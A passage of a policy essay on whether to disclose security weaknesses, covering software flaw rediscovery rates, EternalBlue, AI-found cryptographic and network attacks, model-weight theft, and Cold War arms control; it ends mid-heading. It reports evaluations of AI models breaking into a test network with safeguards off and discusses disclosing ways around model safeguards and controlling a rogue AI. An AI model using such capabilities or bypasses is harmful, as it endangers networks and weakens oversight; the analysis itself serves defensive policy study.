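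A patch also discloses the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old program with the new one and work out what the maker changed. Users who have not installed the patch remain vulnerable. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, tracked attacks on flaws before and after publication and patching. Attacks spiked and then gradually declined when a maker patched a flaw that the public had not known about, but patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

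*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that finders announced to everyone at once with flaws that they disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure brought the first attacks sooner and spread them to more targets, but did not change the total number of attacks. Limited disclosure seems to have given defenders more time without making attackers give up. Full disclosure also helped attackers more in periods when finders were reporting many flaws, perhaps because security staff had too much to do.

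### When the finder is a government

A government that finds a flaw can report it to the maker or keep it to use against others. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies consider each flaw together. "Equities" means the interests at stake. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a talk based on research at RAND, Ablon sorts these interests into four groups: defence, intelligence and law enforcement operations, commerce, and relations with other countries. The White House published the rules in November 2017, but the government does not tell the public which flaws it has kept.

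In 2015 the National Security Agency said it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. But that figure does not show how serious the remaining flaws were, or whether the agency used some of the flaws before disclosing them.

A government that keeps a software flaw secret can use it as a weapon, but this also leaves its own citizens exposed, because they often use the same software as its targets. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue the following month. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry infected more than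 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

Critics of the NSA can say that if it had reported the flaw when it found it, users would have had years to install the patch instead of two months. The agency's supporters can reply that many victims ignored the patch in 2017 and might have ignored an earlier one. Both are probably right, but an earlier report would still have made the stolen tool much less valuable.

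Reporting a flaw also weakens deterrence if MAIM depends partly on the threat of hacking. A patch protects everyone who installs it, including a rival's AI laboratory, so each flaw that a government reports in widely used software makes its rivals' projects a little harder to sabotage. The government's own projects become safer too, so reporting may still benefit a country with more to protect.

Coordinated disclosure can also fail to put defenders first if a product's maker has to tell a government about a flaw before the patch is ready. Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report flaws in them to its industry ministry within 48 hours, so anyone who reports a flaw to such a company may also be informing the Chinese government.

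### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The value of keeping a flaw depends heavily on the chance that someone else will find it. Suppose an agency would gain *G* by keeping a flaw for a year, and its country would lose *L* if someone else found the flaw and used it. If the chance of that happening is *r*, the agency should keep the flaw only when

*G* > *r* × *L*

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 100, both invented values, the agency should keep the flaw secret if *r* is below 10 per cent and report it if *r* is higher. Two studies from 2017 estimated *r*, one below 10 per cent and the other above.

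Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, obtained data from a private group of researchers on more than 200 programs that exploit zero-days, covering 2002 to 2016. They checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, although a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months. Outsiders found 0.87 per cent of the flaws in a typical 90-day period, 5.76 per cent in a typical year and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years.

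Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 records of flaws in four widely used products. They counted a rediscovery when two separate parties had reported the same flaw. They found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent, more than twice the annual rate in the RAND data and well above the 3 to 5 per cent that Axelrod and Iliev had cited, for two browsers, as a reason to think cyber capabilities last.

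The table below applies these rates to the invented example. It assumes every rediscovery leads to an attack, which overstates the danger because many people who find flaws report them to the maker.

| Flaws studied | Rediscovery rate | Expected loss from keeping a flaw | Better choice if keeping it gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private stock of exploits (Ablon and Bogart) | 5.76% a year | 5.8 | Keep |
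| OpenSSL encryption software (Herr and colleagues) | 3.5% | 3.5 | Keep |
| Chrome browser (Herr and colleagues) | 10.8% | 10.8 | Report |
| Firefox browser (Herr and colleagues) | 14.0% | 14.0 | Report |
| Android phones (Herr and colleagues) | 21.9% | 21.9 | Report |

The OpenSSL figure is based on only two rediscoveries among 57 flaws, and the records are incomplete. They list only one finder for Heartbleed, a flaw that two groups found within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years.

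The private stock in Ablon and Bogart's study is probably closer to what an intelligence agency holds, because the researchers had chosen flaws that were useful for attacks. Such flaws may be harder to find. Bugcrowd, which helps companies pay outsiders to report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9 per cent of its most serious flaws but 28.1 per cent of those in the next tier. But the RAND data set is small, and other researchers cannot check it because it is private. A later RAND report found that flaws in information technology infrastructure had lasted only about three years on average, which was still longer than flaws in other kinds of software.

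Both studies probably miss some rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw after the maker has patched it, so Herr and colleagues could see duplicates only during the short period before the patch. Others have much longer to find a flaw that an agency keeps for years. Ablon and Bogart counted flaws that became public, but Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry most about adversaries who find a flaw and also keep quiet.

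In the original version of their paper, from July 2017, Herr and colleagues suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the American government had kept secret and others had rediscovered. By October they had removed duplicate records generated by Google's testing software, which lowered the rediscovery rate for Chrome. They also dropped the estimate about government flaws, acknowledging that no public research showed what kinds of flaws the government held.

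Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for a low rediscovery rate, and either could support keeping a flaw secret. If flaws are very hard to find, others probably won't find the same one. If software contains a great many flaws, reporting one does little for users because an attacker can find another. But the rate is not zero, so someone who thinks the possible harm is severe could still prefer to report every flaw.

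Neither study measures the risk that someone will steal an agency's tools. The Shadow Brokers did not need to rediscover the EternalBlue flaw, because they had obtained the NSA's own tool. An agency should therefore add the chance of theft to *r*. In the invented example, a 5 per cent chance of theft would make reporting the better choice even at the RAND rate.

### Whether defenders can use what they learn

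Most of this evidence concerns software, which is unusually easy to repair. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Oxford researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether AI researchers should rely on this evidence, and set out a way to compare what attackers and defenders gain from a publication.

Attackers gain most when they can apply the published knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone." The kind of material published affects who is in that zone. A scientific insight might help an advanced laboratory that had just missed it, whereas finished computer code helps people with much less skill.

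Defenders gain little from disclosure if they already knew about the problem or cannot act on what they learn. They benefit only if enough people work on a solution, an effective one exists, and it reaches those who need it. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, but fixing a weakness in a common type of lock requires work on each building.

In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. In computer security, Blaze's field, people expected a published flaw to lead to a repair. But the locks couldn't be fixed with a software update, and Blaze acknowledged that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe use the case to warn against applying one field's disclosure habits to another.

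Shevlane and Dafoe thought publication would often be less helpful in AI than in computer security because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, exploiting people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. That tendency is useful in daily life and hard to change. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but someone would have to monitor private calls to use it, and attackers can train their systems to avoid detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

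Shevlane and Dafoe were arguing partly against researchers who had defended publishing powerful text generators by comparing them to software flaws. Those researchers said that malicious groups could easily build their own generators and that defenders needed to study the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that less capable attackers matter too.

Someone about to publish might also say that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this excuse and ask what policy the whole field should follow, since otherwise every team could use the others to justify publishing. This rule is sensible for a profession that can agree on standards, but less useful to a single government whose rivals don't intend to hold back.

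Their framework covers only people who use knowledge to cause harm on purpose. It deliberately leaves out wider effects, such as military instability, that matter for deterrence. A publication might help defenders repair their networks and still frighten a rival into preparing for war. It might also discourage a rival from attacking by helping to make an attack less likely to succeed.

### When AI finds the flaws

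By 2026 AI systems could find weaknesses that human experts had missed. One clear example is HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate in an American government competition for signatures that would withstand attack by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the Mythos model found a much better attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from one researcher, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

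The attack cut the expected computation needed to break HAWK's smallest version from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to provide the security its designers had intended, which removed much of its appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and made it public on 28 July. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) gave the mathematics, and Anthropic released code that demonstrated the attack. HAWK was no longer a candidate as of 29 July, according to the conference slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so Anthropic could publish a complete working method without putting any system in use at risk.

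This is close to the best case in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. The designers could remove the weakness by abandoning the scheme, and no users had to replace anything. A similar weakness in a code that banks and governments already rely on would be much harder to handle, because replacing the code could take years. Anthropic acknowledged that researchers had not settled what to do in that situation. The American government's announcement of 2 December 2026 shows one possible compromise. It mentioned weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems" without naming them, which alerts defenders, but they cannot tell from that sentence alone what to replace.

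AI has also made some attacks faster and cheaper. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberate way in, and had security specialists review the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

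The test conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. But at $50 an attempt, an attacker who fails at one company can try many others. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand attacks, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

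Evidence from real products supports the same conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, describes challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

These abilities should raise the rediscovery rate, because many people can direct similar models at the same code, so the rates from 2017 are no longer a reliable guide. A group with the best private model may still have a head start, but it could be short. In 2026 AISI found that two recent Chinese models with downloadable weights were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that it could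 not predict from this result how soon downloadable models would match the jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. If they did so within a year, an agency that kept a flaw secret for several years would be taking a much larger risk than agencies did in the past.

The time between a patch and an attack was already shrinking before these models appeared. Google's security company Mandiant estimated that, excluding zero-days, attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five days in 2023. A joint government advisory quoted in Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) found that attackers still had the most success within two years of a flaw's publication, because many users are slow to patch.

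Defenders can use the same AI systems as attackers. Software makers also have the advantage of knowing their own code, and programmes such as Project Glasswing can give them access to a powerful model before the public gets it. But finding a flaw is now often quicker than checking and repairing it. Mythos took a week to discover an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard encryption method, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct. The company reported that the people who check and repair software flaws were also struggling to keep up.

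Attackers can be less careful than defenders. If their attack code fails, they can try another approach, but a faulty patch can shut down a hospital's computers. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that hurried patching could cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the NSA.

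AI makes it harder to choose a disclosure deadline. Ninety days may be too short for a software maker with thousands of reports to check, but too long if an attacker's model can find the same flaw in a week. People who find flaws could help by reporting the most dangerous ones first and including a tested fix. Publishing everything at once would be a mistake, because attackers benefit most from full disclosure when defenders are busiest.

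In the longer run, defenders might gain the advantage. If AI systems check most programs before anyone uses them, attackers will have fewer flaws to find. Older equipment would remain a problem, especially where the maker has gone out of business or no longer issues patches. Ablon and Bogart call flaws in such products "immortal", and better methods of finding them will help attackers as long as people use the products.

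### Defensive playbooks for AI

A defensive playbook usually describes many general weaknesses, so readers cannot fix them just by installing a patch. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 38 ways thieves might steal a model's weights, from attacking software to recruiting insiders. It also defines five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought no AI company could yet reach the fifth level.

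Capable intelligence agencies would have learned little from the list, since they have long used similar routes to steal other secrets. A criminal group or a smaller state with some skill might have found a route it had overlooked, but it would still have needed a method, a target and often an accomplice.

AI companies had more to gain, because many had grown quickly and their managers were not used to protecting something that a foreign intelligence service might badly want. A company could act on some of the advice within months, for example by keeping fewer copies of its weights and letting fewer employees access them. The security levels also give governments and customers a common standard. An auditor can check a company's claim to meet the third level, which makes it much more informative than a claim that its model is "secure".

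The case for publishing at this level of detail is therefore good. It would be much weaker for a report that named a company and listed which of the 38 routes were still open. The company's security staff would need that report, and a few officials might too, but most other readers could do nothing useful with it.

In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It explains how AI companies and their customers can voluntarily report attacks and weaknesses to the agency, what information to include, and how the agency may pass it on. Senders can label a report to limit how widely recipients share it.

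These instructions show a company that has just discovered an intrusion whom to contact, and they reveal very little to a foreign intelligence service about any particular weakness. The sensitive information is in the reports that companies send. Gathering those reports in one place creates a risk similar to the one at the NSA, because anyone who stole them could find many unrepaired weaknesses at once.

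The disclosure routine for software flaws also fits AI models imperfectly. In September 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published advice on adapting it to AI safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. A programmer can often remove a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a way around a model's safeguards may depend on what the model learned in training, and a fix that blocks one wording may miss others. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add a filter for all its users, but it cannot make people who have already downloaded the weights accept a fix.

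Reporting weaknesses in a model's safeguards privately first makes sense when the developer controls access to the model. For downloadable models, publication may warn businesses not to rely on the safeguards, but it also shows every user how to remove them. Whoever finds the weakness could warn that the safeguards fail without publishing the method.

### Weaknesses that take years to repair

Physical weaknesses are often easy to see and slow to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of drones attacking oil facilities. A drone can approach from many directions and strike many points, so blocking one path does not protect the facility. Data centres have a similar problem, as the attacks in the Gulf showed in March 2026. A government can add guards and air defences, but it cannot quickly move a large building or hide it from satellites.

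A paper that says only that AI data centers are vulnerable gives a capable rival little help, but publishing details is more dangerous. A study that identified the one piece of electrical equipment a particular site could not run without would save an attacker a good deal of work, and the site's owner might wait years for a replacement.

The following table applies the same reasoning to several kinds of weakness. The judgements are rough and assume an attacker with some skill, but not one of the strongest states.

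| Weakness | Would the attacker find it anyway? | How long would a repair take? | Who probably gains first from publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a popular program | Often, and sooner with AI | Days or weeks to patch, longer for all users to install | Defenders, if the maker hears first |
| Flaw in a code that nobody has deployed | Perhaps | Almost no time, if the designers withdraw it | Defenders |
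| Flaw in a code already in wide use | Perhaps | Possibly years | Attackers |
| General routes for stealing model weights | Many of them | Months for some, years for others | Defenders |
| Specific gaps at a named data centre | With some effort | Months or years | Attackers |
| Dependence on a few chip factories | Yes | Many years | Neither gains much at first |

Everyone in the industry knows that a few factories make the best chips, so publishing another study of this supply chain weakness would hardly help an attacker. It might not help defenders either, because a known weakness gets fixed only if someone has the money and the motive to fix it. Countries that relied on Chinese rare earths, for example, mostly waited for China to halt exports before investing in alternatives.

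Shevlane and Dafoe draw on research by Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel, who considered whether a government should publish weaknesses in nuclear power plants. Their answer depended partly on whether terrorists already knew about the weaknesses, and partly on whether the government could use disclosure to get them fixed. Telling the owner and the regulator privately usually makes more sense when a weakness is specific to one site. A weakness across an industry may need publicity, because no single owner can fix it and investors or voters may have to pay.

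Some weaknesses are gaps in the law, which a government can hardly fix in secret. Colgan and colleagues found that American officials had no lawful way to cut off a rogue AI system's electricity fast enough. Congress would have to pass a law to give them that power, and anyone who read the bill could infer that they lacked it.

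## Does published strategy teach rivals restraint or provoke them?

Fixing a weakness limits a rival's options, but publishing a strategy may also change the rival's intentions. An argument for mutual restraint might persuade its officials, or they might see it as a threat and arm in response. American strategists published a great deal during the Cold War, and Soviet readers reacted in both ways.

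### How an American argument reached Moscow

The most hopeful example concerns missile defence. Around 1960 a group of American scientists and strategists, including Thomas Schelling, worked out a theory of arms control in books, articles and conference papers. They thought two hostile states would both be safer if neither could gain by striking first. This implied that missile defences could be dangerous. A state might be tempted to strike first if it expected to shoot down whatever missiles its enemy had left. Its enemy would then have to build more missiles, or launch them early in a crisis for fear of losing them.

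*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits this group with a key role in bringing about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Adler called the group an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. Since the two powers had never fought a nuclear war, their leaders had no experience to go on and relied on the experts' theories and models. In Adler's account, policy ideas evolve. Experts propose them, politicians select some, institutions preserve those, and they may then spread to other countries.

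Arms control theory spread through meetings as well as print. Soviet and American scientists met at the Pugwash conferences from 1957, and a smaller group from the two countries met during the 1960s. Soviet physicists could question the theory at these meetings before taking it home, which probably made it easier to accept than a demand from Washington.

The Soviet leadership at first rejected the American argument against missile defence. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met President Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told Kosygin that a Soviet missile defence would force the United States to build more missiles. By McNamara's account, Kosygin went red in the face and insisted that defence was moral and offence was not. McNamara repeated his argument in a public speech that September. The following March, the physicists Richard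 Garwin and Hans Bethe explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat a missile defence, for example with decoys.

Some Soviet scientists already agreed with McNamara. In a secret letter in July 1967, Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged the leadership to accept an American proposal that neither side build missile defences. He asked to publish an article on the subject, but officials refused. In June 1968 the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government would discuss limits on defensive as well as offensive missiles, and talks began in late 1969. The resulting treaty allowed each side two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each.

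### Other explanations for the treaty

The Soviet Union had reasons to sign that did not depend on American theories. Missile defence was expensive and worked badly, and the system around Moscow got only about half the launchers planned. The Soviet Union also had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States in 1967, but it had roughly caught up by the time the talks were under way, so an agreement would no longer hold it to a smaller force.

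A third explanation is bargaining. In August 1969 President Nixon's missile defence programme survived in the Senate by one vote. Soviet leaders could then gain from a treaty, because it would stop a rival with better technology from building a better system.

Each of these explanations fits the dates, and none requires Soviet leaders to have believed that vulnerability was good for them. They kept spending heavily on air defence and civil defence after 1972, and they built a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty, as their foreign minister admitted in 1989. Adler offered his account as an alternative to structural realism, the theory that the distribution of power largely determines what states do, but structural realism could easily explain the treaty.

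Sakharov's letter is better evidence for Adler's argument than anything Soviet diplomats said in public, because he wrote it in secret and could not have meant it to impress Americans. But Soviet leaders did not take his advice that year, and a physicist of his ability might have reached the same conclusion without reading McNamara.

Cost and parity explain why the Soviet Union wanted to limit weapons, but they don't explain as well which weapons it agreed to limit. In 1967 Kosygin wanted to discuss offensive missiles and leave defences alone. By 1972 his government had accepted strict limits on defences and much looser ones on offensive missiles. Fear of American technology explains some of that change, but the published argument probably helped by giving both sides a reason to limit defences.

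Even on the most favourable reading, the argument took five years after Glassboro, and more than ten after the early writings, to lead to a signed treaty. MAIM's proponents hope to gain only a few years.

### Two speeches in Ann Arbor

The US Defense Department made two public disclosures in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 1962. They show how much the effect of a disclosure can depend on its subject.

In the first speech, in June, McNamara said that in a nuclear war the United States would aim at the enemy's military forces, not its cities, which would give the enemy a reason to spare American cities. He hoped to make a nuclear war less destructive. In July, Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky attacked the speech in *Red Star*, the Soviet military newspaper, as evidence that the Americans were preparing to strike first. His reading was hostile but had some basis, because missiles aimed at enemy missiles are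 most useful before those missiles launch. A plan to destroy the enemy's forces therefore looks much like a plan for a surprise attack.

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, told an arms control conference about permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States had begun to install them on its weapons in Europe. American officials described the locks openly, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would develop something similar. An academic journal printed the speech in 1963.

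A lock of this kind still works after a rival learns about it, provided the codes stay secret. The Americans also stood to gain if the Soviets copied the idea, because a rogue Soviet officer would then find it harder to start a war. The Soviet Union later developed its own locks, but it is not clear that the speech had much to do with this. In the early 1960s the Soviets kept many warheads apart from their missiles and had the KGB guard them, so they were already worried about unauthorised use.

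Methods for keeping an AI system under its operators' control resemble the locks on nuclear weapons. A laboratory that publishes one gives up little deterrence and becomes safer if a foreign laboratory adopts it. The drawback is that a laboratory that trusts its controls may build a more dangerous system, just as a government that trusts its locks may keep more weapons ready to fire.

American writing about how to fight a nuclear war continued to alarm Soviet readers. In August 1980 Harold Brown, by then defence secretary, publicly explained a new directive on nuclear targeting. It called for forces that could fight a prolonged nuclear war and threaten the Soviet leadership, and Brown said it was meant to convince Moscow that it could not win such a war. Soviet commentators said Washington was planning to fight and win one. The same summer, two American strategists published an article called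 "Victory Is Possible". In 1981 the KGB began a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack.

American publications alone do not explain the search. The United States was also preparing to put fast, accurate missiles in Europe, which would have worried Soviet generals whatever anyone in Washington wrote. The Soviet press had propaganda reasons for sounding alarmed.

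Americans read Soviet publications in the same way. *Military Strategy*, edited by Sokolovsky, discussed how to win a nuclear war and appeared in English in 1963. In 1977 the historian Richard Pipes used Soviet military writing to argue that Moscow thought it could fight and win such a war. Each side treated the other's war plans as sincere and its peaceful statements as propaganda. A foreign reader of *Superintelligence Strategy* could easily take its escalating steps of sabotage seriously and dismiss the hope for a verified agreement.

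### Why it is hard to reassure a rival

A state could try to calm such fears by letting its rival inspect its activities. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains why this seldom happens. Inspectors need enough access to catch cheating, but the same access can show the rival what to attack. States can agree to limit arms only if some level of access is enough to prove compliance without endangering the inspected state.

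Coe and Vaynman's cases include the United Nations inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998, American and British forces bombed targets in Iraq, including sites that belonged to those services.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a similar problem in the talks on banning nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. In early 1963 they asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviets, who saw inspections as a chance to spy, offered three. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

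A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a published strategy could affect such talks. Suppose a state that cheats on an AI limit gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 15 if inspectors catch it. If *t* is the chance that they catch it, cheating is worth

10(1 − *t*) − 15*t* = 10 − 25*t*

The state will comply only if *t* is above 0.4. But the access that produces this chance also exposes the state to harm equal to *E* × *t*, where *E* measures how much damage the rival could do with what its inspectors learn. If an agreement is worth *A* to the state, it will accept inspections only when *t* is below *A*/*E*.

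| Situation | Value of an agreement (*A*) | Harm from exposure (*E*) | Highest *t* the state accepts | Can an agreement work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors learn little of military use | 6 | 12 | 0.50 | Yes |
| The rival has published plans to attack the inspected sites | 6 | 16 | 0.375 | No |
| The plans also make the state more eager for a deal | 8 | 16 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Inspectors also learn important commercial and military secrets | 8 | 30 | 0.27 | No |

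A serious objection to publishing plans for sabotage is that a government that has read about strikes on data centres has more reason to keep foreign inspectors out of its own (second row). Publication could therefore prevent an agreement even if nobody ever attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that they expect the threat of sabotage to make states want an agreement more (third row). Publication therefore helps only if it raises the value of an agreement by a larger proportion than it raises the harm from exposure, and nobody has measured either effect.

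The last row may be the closest to AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Technologies fall into this zone when their civilian and military uses look alike and are both deeply embedded in a country's economy and armed forces. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft, but one checking whether an AI model had military uses might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces used it.

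For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe think an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work for the most general AI models. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. Companies might join to avoid losing access to valuable markets.

Their argument is more convincing for a ban on military uses than for the kind of limit MAIM's proponents want. A rule against fully autonomous AI research would apply to military and civilian work alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Daley considers a more modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computing power. Data centres are visible, and chips might one day use cryptography to prove how much computing they had done without revealing what it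 was.

This would reduce the exposure but not remove it. Daley warns that better tools for analysing the records would help inspectors infer other secrets as well as detect cheating. He adds that a state that expects a small lead to become a permanent advantage would have little reason to warn its rivals. Publishing the claim that superintelligence will bring lasting dominance may therefore discourage the leading state from accepting even this modest agreement.

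Leaders may also feel less urgency about controlling AI than they did about nuclear weapons. *The Path of Most Resistance*, a paper published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that leaders have less reason to develop controls for technologies with intangible harms and many uses, especially if controls mean giving up a national advantage.

### Whether more information makes rivals calmer

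Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the main danger is uncertainty. In her paper for the same collection, she writes that governments are most likely to miscalculate before artificial general intelligence arrives, when they cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would accept faster development if it came with more openness. Governments and companies could publish test results and the amount of computing power they use without revealing how their models work.

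Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in the collection that speed is dangerous because companies in a race cut corners on safety. He and Kreps also disagree about how long the uncertain period will last. Kreps assumed that full artificial general intelligence was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since they wrote has been much closer to Brundage's forecast, so governments may have little time to build the habits of openness that Kreps recommends.

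Karl Mueller of RAND puts more weight on what leaders believe than on how much they know. A government might attack a foreign AI project because it fears the project is about to produce an unbeatable weapon, even if no such weapon is possible. Mueller therefore advises a country that is ahead to avoid "overselling" the military potential of AI when its rival feels insecure. He recognises that this will be difficult, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to make bold predictions, and the American government has relatively little influence on how AI is portrayed.

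Some publications would be consistent with both Kreps's and Mueller's advice, such as an honest test result showing that a rival's lead is smaller than its opponents feared. But an accurate report that a country was six months from a decisive breakthrough would reduce uncertainty and might provoke the attack that Mueller wants to prevent.

By Mueller's standard, the most provocative part of *Superintelligence Strategy* may be its premise about dominance rather than its escalation ladder. A Chinese official who accepted that premise might support mutual limits, but might also conclude that China had to achieve dominance first.

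Open debate can also make a rival less afraid. In another paper in the collection, Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence is unlikely to end mutual nuclear vulnerability. He reasons that even a state with enormous economic and military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could preserve its ability to retaliate with decoys, systems that are not connected to any network, and other ways of delivering a bomb. A government persuaded by this would have less reason to panic about falling behind.

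Mueller's advice on defence is the easiest to follow openly. Spare data centres and better means of tracing an attack protect a country without giving it much new power to hurt anyone, so publishing plans for them should worry a rival much less than publishing plans for sabotage. However, Mueller points out that MAIM would require a state to leave its AI projects vulnerable to reassure its rivals, which it cannot do while fully protecting them.

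### What happened after the Stokes report

The Stokes report of August 2026 is a recent test of how a rival responds to published strategy. CNAS's summary of the report lists nine recommendations, including diplomatic channels with China and an exercise on when and how to intervene. The summary does not mention military strikes, and it warns that building artificial general intelligence would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance.

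Stokes discussed military strikes as one option, but *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama* (2026), from the French technology site Developpez.com, quotes him calling them the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. Strikes attracted the headlines anyway. Wilkins (2026) called his article *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, and Hu Xijin told Chinese readers that the report openly advocated such extreme options. The proposal for diplomacy and the doubts about dominance, which might have reassured a Chinese reader, received much less attention.

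Hu wanted China to treat any strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He wrote that it should respond by attacking American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region and targets in the United States, using long-range missiles with conventional warheads. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. He said he did not want a war, and that American hardliners should not even dare to think about a strike.

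This looks like provocation, since one proposal for attack led to another. But Hu's response is also an example of deterrence by punishment, which an American strategist might have advised China to adopt. Hu had often called for a larger nuclear arsenal before the report, which gave him an occasion to repeat the demand.

Other Chinese responses objected to the way Americans were thinking about AI. Kankan News quoted Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute as saying that Americans were treating artificial general intelligence as a weapon to contain, like nuclear arms. He thought it would be more like the internet, a foundation for nearly every other technology. If many Chinese officials agree with him, they will see a threat against a large AI project as an attack on their country's economic future, and a red line will be harder to justify to them. The Chinese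 news site Guancha complained in *Extremely Reckless* that openly discussing strikes would itself poison the atmosphere.

But because the proposal was public, Chinese readers could also see that Americans disagreed about it. Hu and Guancha both reported the objections of William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who called such strikes extremely reckless. Hu also reported that Stokes admitted a strike could drag the two countries into a general war. If a classified version of the proposal had leaked instead, the objections might not have come with it, and Chinese officials would have had better reason to think it was government policy.

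None of these writers speaks for the Chinese government. Judging China's policy by its angriest commentators would be a mistake, as would judging American policy by Stokes. While these writers were arguing, the two governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety, according to a Reuters report cited by i-Media. Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI safeguards in May and agreed to set up a channel for further talks.

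### Whether open debate has produced rules

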